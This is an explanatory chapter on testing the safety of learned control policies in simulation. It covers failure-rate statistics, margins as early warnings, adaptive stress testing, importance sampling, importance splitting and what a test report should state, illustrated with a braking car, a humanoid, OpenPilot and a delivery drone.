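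These conditions were favourable because a stopped car is safe and the filter could query the simulator. The violation counts also exclude the violations the filter learned from, because counting begins only when the task policy starts training.

The last assumption leaves the problem of dependence unsolved. For example, one policy for the car heading towards the wall might brake in time by itself, while another always coasts and relies on the filter to brake at the same moment. With the filter in place, the two behave identically and earn the same return, so they are equally good by the theorem's standard. If the filter fails or an engineer removes it, only the first policy stops the car.

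RECREG trains the task policy to stop proposing actions that the filter rejects by giving each one a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards can't be negative. If the filter wrongly rejects a good action, the policy learns to avoid that action too. If a policy might later run without its filter, the engineer should train it with a penalty like this and then check in simulation how it behaves without the filter.

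## Using margins to test a policy before deployment

A policy that completes 300 test runs without failing could still have a failure rate of almost 1%. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 runs with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the tester can exclude rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ runs without a failure exclude rates above about $3/n$ at this confidence level. Excluding rates above 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 such runs, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

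Measuring a rate takes more runs than excluding one. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give the number that plain counting needs:

$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $p$ is the failure rate and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error as a fraction of it. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a standard error of 20%, this comes to about 250,000 runs.

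Testing a policy can take longer than training it when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When they compared 50 versions saved during training, 36 had not fallen by the end of random testing, so counting falls could not rank those 36.

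Measuring margins gives a tester more information from the same runs because near misses are more common than failures. Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic. They counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure. This happened in about one run in 10,000, while times below 0.8 seconds occurred in about one in 1,000. In 5,000 runs, a tester would expect about five runs below 0.8 seconds but only 0.5 failures on average.

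### Whether near misses predict failures

Near misses are useful only if policies with small margins later fail more often. *MARGIN* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot-arm programs that a language model wrote and debugged in simulation. These programs are not trained policies, but they pose the same problem for a tester. Of the 80 programs, 78 succeeded in all 15 debugging scenes, but those 78 accounted for 53 of the 73 failures in other scenes.

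The margin here is the share of the 1,000-step time limit left unused in the slowest successful run. One program needed 990 steps in its slowest run, for a margin of 0.01, and later failed in 5 of 30 new scenes.

Duan and colleagues tested 72 programs with perfect debugging scores in 30 new scenes each. Programs with a margin below 0.25 failed in 4.0% of runs, and the others failed in 1.35%. The ratio is about 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 7.85, which only just excludes equal failure rates. A second benchmark with 90 programs gave a similar ratio of 3.7. Some of the effect arises because certain groups of tasks are harder, which both lowers margins and causes failures. The margin predicted failure less well among programs in the same group.

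A small margin is a good reason to test a program further, but a large margin is only weak evidence that it won't fail. The low-margin programs made up a fifth of the total but produced 18 of the 41 failures. The other 23 came from programs with larger margins.

The margin also became less informative once it was a target. Duan and colleagues had the language model rewrite 15 low-margin programs to finish sooner. The average run became 10.7% shorter, and failures near the time limit fell from 3.3% to 0.8% of runs. But other failures rose from 2.7% to 4.4%, so the total fell only from 6.0% to 5.2%, which could be chance. If designers train or repair a policy to increase a margin, testers should judge the policy by its failures in new tests or by a different margin.

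### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for failures, a tester can look for them. Falsification is a search for any conditions under which the policy fails, and it often uses the margin as a guide:

1. Choose which conditions to vary, such as road friction, starting speed and sensor delay.
2. Run the policy and record its lowest margin.
3. Have an optimizer propose conditions that are likely to give a lower margin.
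4. Repeat until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

In the earlier example, the car that braked at once stopped 5 metres from the wall on a dry road and 1.4 metres from it on a damp one. The car passed both tests, but an optimizer can use the drop in margin to direct the search toward more slippery roads. When the road limits braking to 6 metres per second squared, the car crashes.

A search that considers only the margin may return failures that almost never happen. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Their method looks for the most likely failure instead. A reinforcement learning agent takes control of the environment and chooses a disturbance $x$ at each step, such as a gust of wind or a move by another vehicle. Its reward is

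$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how far the run was from failing), and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of the disturbance. The miss distance guides the agent before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failures the agent learns to favor the most likely sequence. Suppose a one-in-a-million gust would cause a crash, and so would three moderate gusts with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The log-probability is −13.8 for the single gust and −9.0 for the three moderate gusts together, so the agent chooses the moderate gusts, which are 125 times as likely.

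Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. The search needs no access to the system's internal state because it can control a simulator through its random seed. A variant runs two systems side by side and searches for failures that occur in only one of them, which is useful for comparing a new version with the old one.

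Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to return unavoidable failures and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge of the driving task to the reward and found a wider range of failures. A tester can also replay each case with a better controller. If that controller fails too, the case is weak evidence against the policy.

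When a simulator reports only pass or fail, a learned failure predictor can replace the margin. Weaker versions of an agent fail often during training, frequently in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues used these earlier outcomes to train a network that predicts failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find failures of the final agent, they sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process.

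This reduced the expected number of episodes before the first failure from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated racing car (medians over five agents). The humanoid search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was simpler and often helped too, but for one humanoid it found no failures. The predictor can misdirect the search if the final agent fails in ways that its earlier versions did not.

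### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

The guided search made the humanoid fall in about 1 in 33 episodes, although its actual failure rate was 1 in 110,000. The search chooses the conditions, so the share of runs that fail depends on how effective the search is. For the same reason, an unsuccessful search doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

Importance sampling corrects for the choice of conditions. Each failure counts in proportion to how common its conditions are in reality compared with the test:

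$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

$p(x_i)$ is the probability of condition $x_i$ in operation, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of drives are on ice, but the tester makes half of 1,000 runs icy. Ten runs fail, all of them icy. Each failure has a weight of $p(x_i)/q(x_i) = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimated failure rate is $10 \times 0.02/1000$, or 1 in 5,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 1 in 100.

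Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose conditions this way. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a rate has to include every kind of failure.

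If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, the test rarely includes it and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, one of which adaptive methods easily overlook. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

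### Importance splitting

Importance splitting uses the margin to reach rare failures in stages. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. The tester chooses a series of falling margin levels, $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K = 0$. If $m$ is the lowest margin in a run and $L_0$ is infinite, then

$$P(m < 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(m < L_k \mid m < L_{k-1})$$

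Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs:

1. Run the policy under 1,000 random conditions and record the lowest margin in each run.
2. Keep the runs that fell below the first level, and copy them until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change the conditions of each copy slightly and rerun it. Accept or reject each change by a rule that favours likely conditions and keeps the margin below the level.
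4. Count how many of the 1,000 are below the next level, and repeat.
5. Multiply the fractions.

With invented numbers for the car, the result might look like this:

| Level | Runs that reach it, out of 1,000 | Fraction | Estimated share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 m from the wall | 50 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| Less than 3 m | 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 |
| Less than 1 m | 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
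| Collision | 200 | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |

The estimate takes 4,000 runs. Direct testing with the same number would expect 0.4 failures and would have a 67% chance of seeing none.

If the runs at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be

$$\sum_k \frac{1-p_k}{1000\,p_k} = \frac{19+9+9+4}{1000} = 0.041$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction at level $k$. That gives a standard error of about 20%, for which plain counting needs almost 250,000 runs. Copies of the same run resemble one another, so the real error is larger. The tester should repeat the whole procedure several times and see how much the answers differ.

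Norden and colleagues used a version that sets the levels automatically by discarding a fixed share of the safest runs at each stage. For the rarest events they tested, its variance was up to ten times smaller than that of plain counting with the same number of simulations. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, plain counting did better.

The estimated rate for OpenPilot was one dangerous event per 1,250 miles. That figure applies to the study's simulated traffic and to a system without the radar that most cars running OpenPilot had at the time. Many of the failures involved heavy rain or direct sunlight on the camera. In one crash, the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made too little allowance for it and accelerated into the car.

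### When a poor margin ruins the estimate

Splitting works only if runs with lower margins are closer to failing. Suppose half of the car's failures come from a brake fault that occurs without warning. The car has plenty of clearance unless the fault happens at the wrong moment, so small changes to a near miss never produce this kind of crash.

With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 1,000 runs contains a crash from the brake fault. The estimate is then about half the true rate. In the other 5% of attempts, one run contains such a crash, copies of that run dominate the later stages, and the estimate is about ten times too high. The average over many attempts is correct, but a tester who makes five attempts has a 77% chance of getting five low estimates that agree.

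A margin unrelated to the failure only wastes effort. If the danger is a rollover and the margin measures clearance, the runs selected at each level roll over no more often than any others. The last fraction is then still 1 in 10,000, the same as it would be without the earlier stages.

Timing can cause the same problem. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that methods that ignore timers are ineffective when a failure is rare because it depends on unlikely timing, such as a backup system starting a moment too late. The levels can also be too far apart. If only one of 1,000 runs reaches the next level, every later copy descends from that run.

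### Concentrating tests on critical moments

Most driving is uneventful, so an agent that learns to challenge an automated car gets little useful experience from ordinary traffic. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They used this data to teach the simulated vehicles around the car when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They then weighted the test results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic, and reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

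Later work used critical moments to improve policies as well as test them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 driving study by Feng's group that trains a specialist policy on avoidable crashes and near misses. The specialist takes over when the risk is high. The paper extends this approach to walking robots and robot arms, using a network that ranks scenarios by their risk of failure.

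In He and colleagues' test on a real arm, weighting reduced the information in the sample. The estimated failure rate for picking up a banana fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, based on 50 weighted trials. But a few trials carried much of the weight, so the 50 gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Even 12 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise.

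### Testing one part of a task at a time

A long mission may contain only a few dangerous seconds, and testers can run those separately. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated delivery drone. They adapted an established form of hazard analysis in which engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard was flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They divided the flight into three phases, which were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They published results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs per condition.

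| Wind | Successful runs past a single tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air, the drone passed the tree every time but came closer than the permitted minimum of 0.25 metres. With three trees and no wind, its success rate fell to 90%.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. Twenty runs are too few to support that conclusion. One failure in 20 is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and even 20 runs without a failure rule out only rates above 14%. The test is better evidence that the policy breaks down somewhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second. They planned to retrain the drone with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results to future work.

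To calculate an overall failure rate from the success rates for separate conditions, a tester needs to know how common each condition is. If 90% of flights past a tree took place in still air and 10% in a wind of 9 metres per second, the observed rates would give an overall failure rate of 4.5%.

### What a test report should state

A failure rate applies only to the policy and conditions tested. The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for the braking car.

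| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure set | Any contact with the wall |
| Policy version | Final network, no random exploration, no safety filter |
| Test distribution | Starts 30–60 m away at 10–20 m/s, braking limit of 6–9 m/s², with the probability of each combination |
| Distribution of minimum margins | Median 14 m, 5th percentile 5 m, 1st percentile 3.6 m |
| Worst cases found | From 31 m at 20 m/s with a braking limit of 6.2 m/s², hits the wall at 4 m/s |
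| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 10,000 runs, 95% interval 0.7 to 1.5 in 10,000, from importance splitting |
| Simulator's known gaps | No brake wear, no delay in the distance sensor |

A report should identify which version of the policy was tested, because failures during training can be a poor guide to failures in use. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training humanoids to copy recorded movements, measures these two kinds of failure separately. During training, the policy acts with added noise under randomized conditions, so it may fail at different points from the finished policy. The report should also state whether a safety filter was running, because a policy may depend on it.

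A policy's measured reliability can depend heavily on the test distribution. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) studies a driving policy that appeared highly reliable under its training conditions, typically one road surface and one starting state. When the tests varied conditions such as friction, weather and the car's initial state, only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials were acceptable. An acceptable trial required the car to complete the manoeuvre and be in a recoverable state when the policy handed back control.

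The interval around a failure rate covers only the error from a limited number of runs. Norden and colleagues note that no search or sampling method can correct for an unrealistic simulator. Engineers can sometimes measure how far the simulator's predictions differ from the real system's behaviour. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a limit on this difference and gives the confidence with which the limit holds.

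The distribution of minimum margins shows how much such a gap could change the failure rate. In the splitting example, one run in 200 came within 3 metres of the wall. If the final clearance in the simulator could be 3 metres too large, all of those runs might be crashes in reality, and the failure rate could be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.
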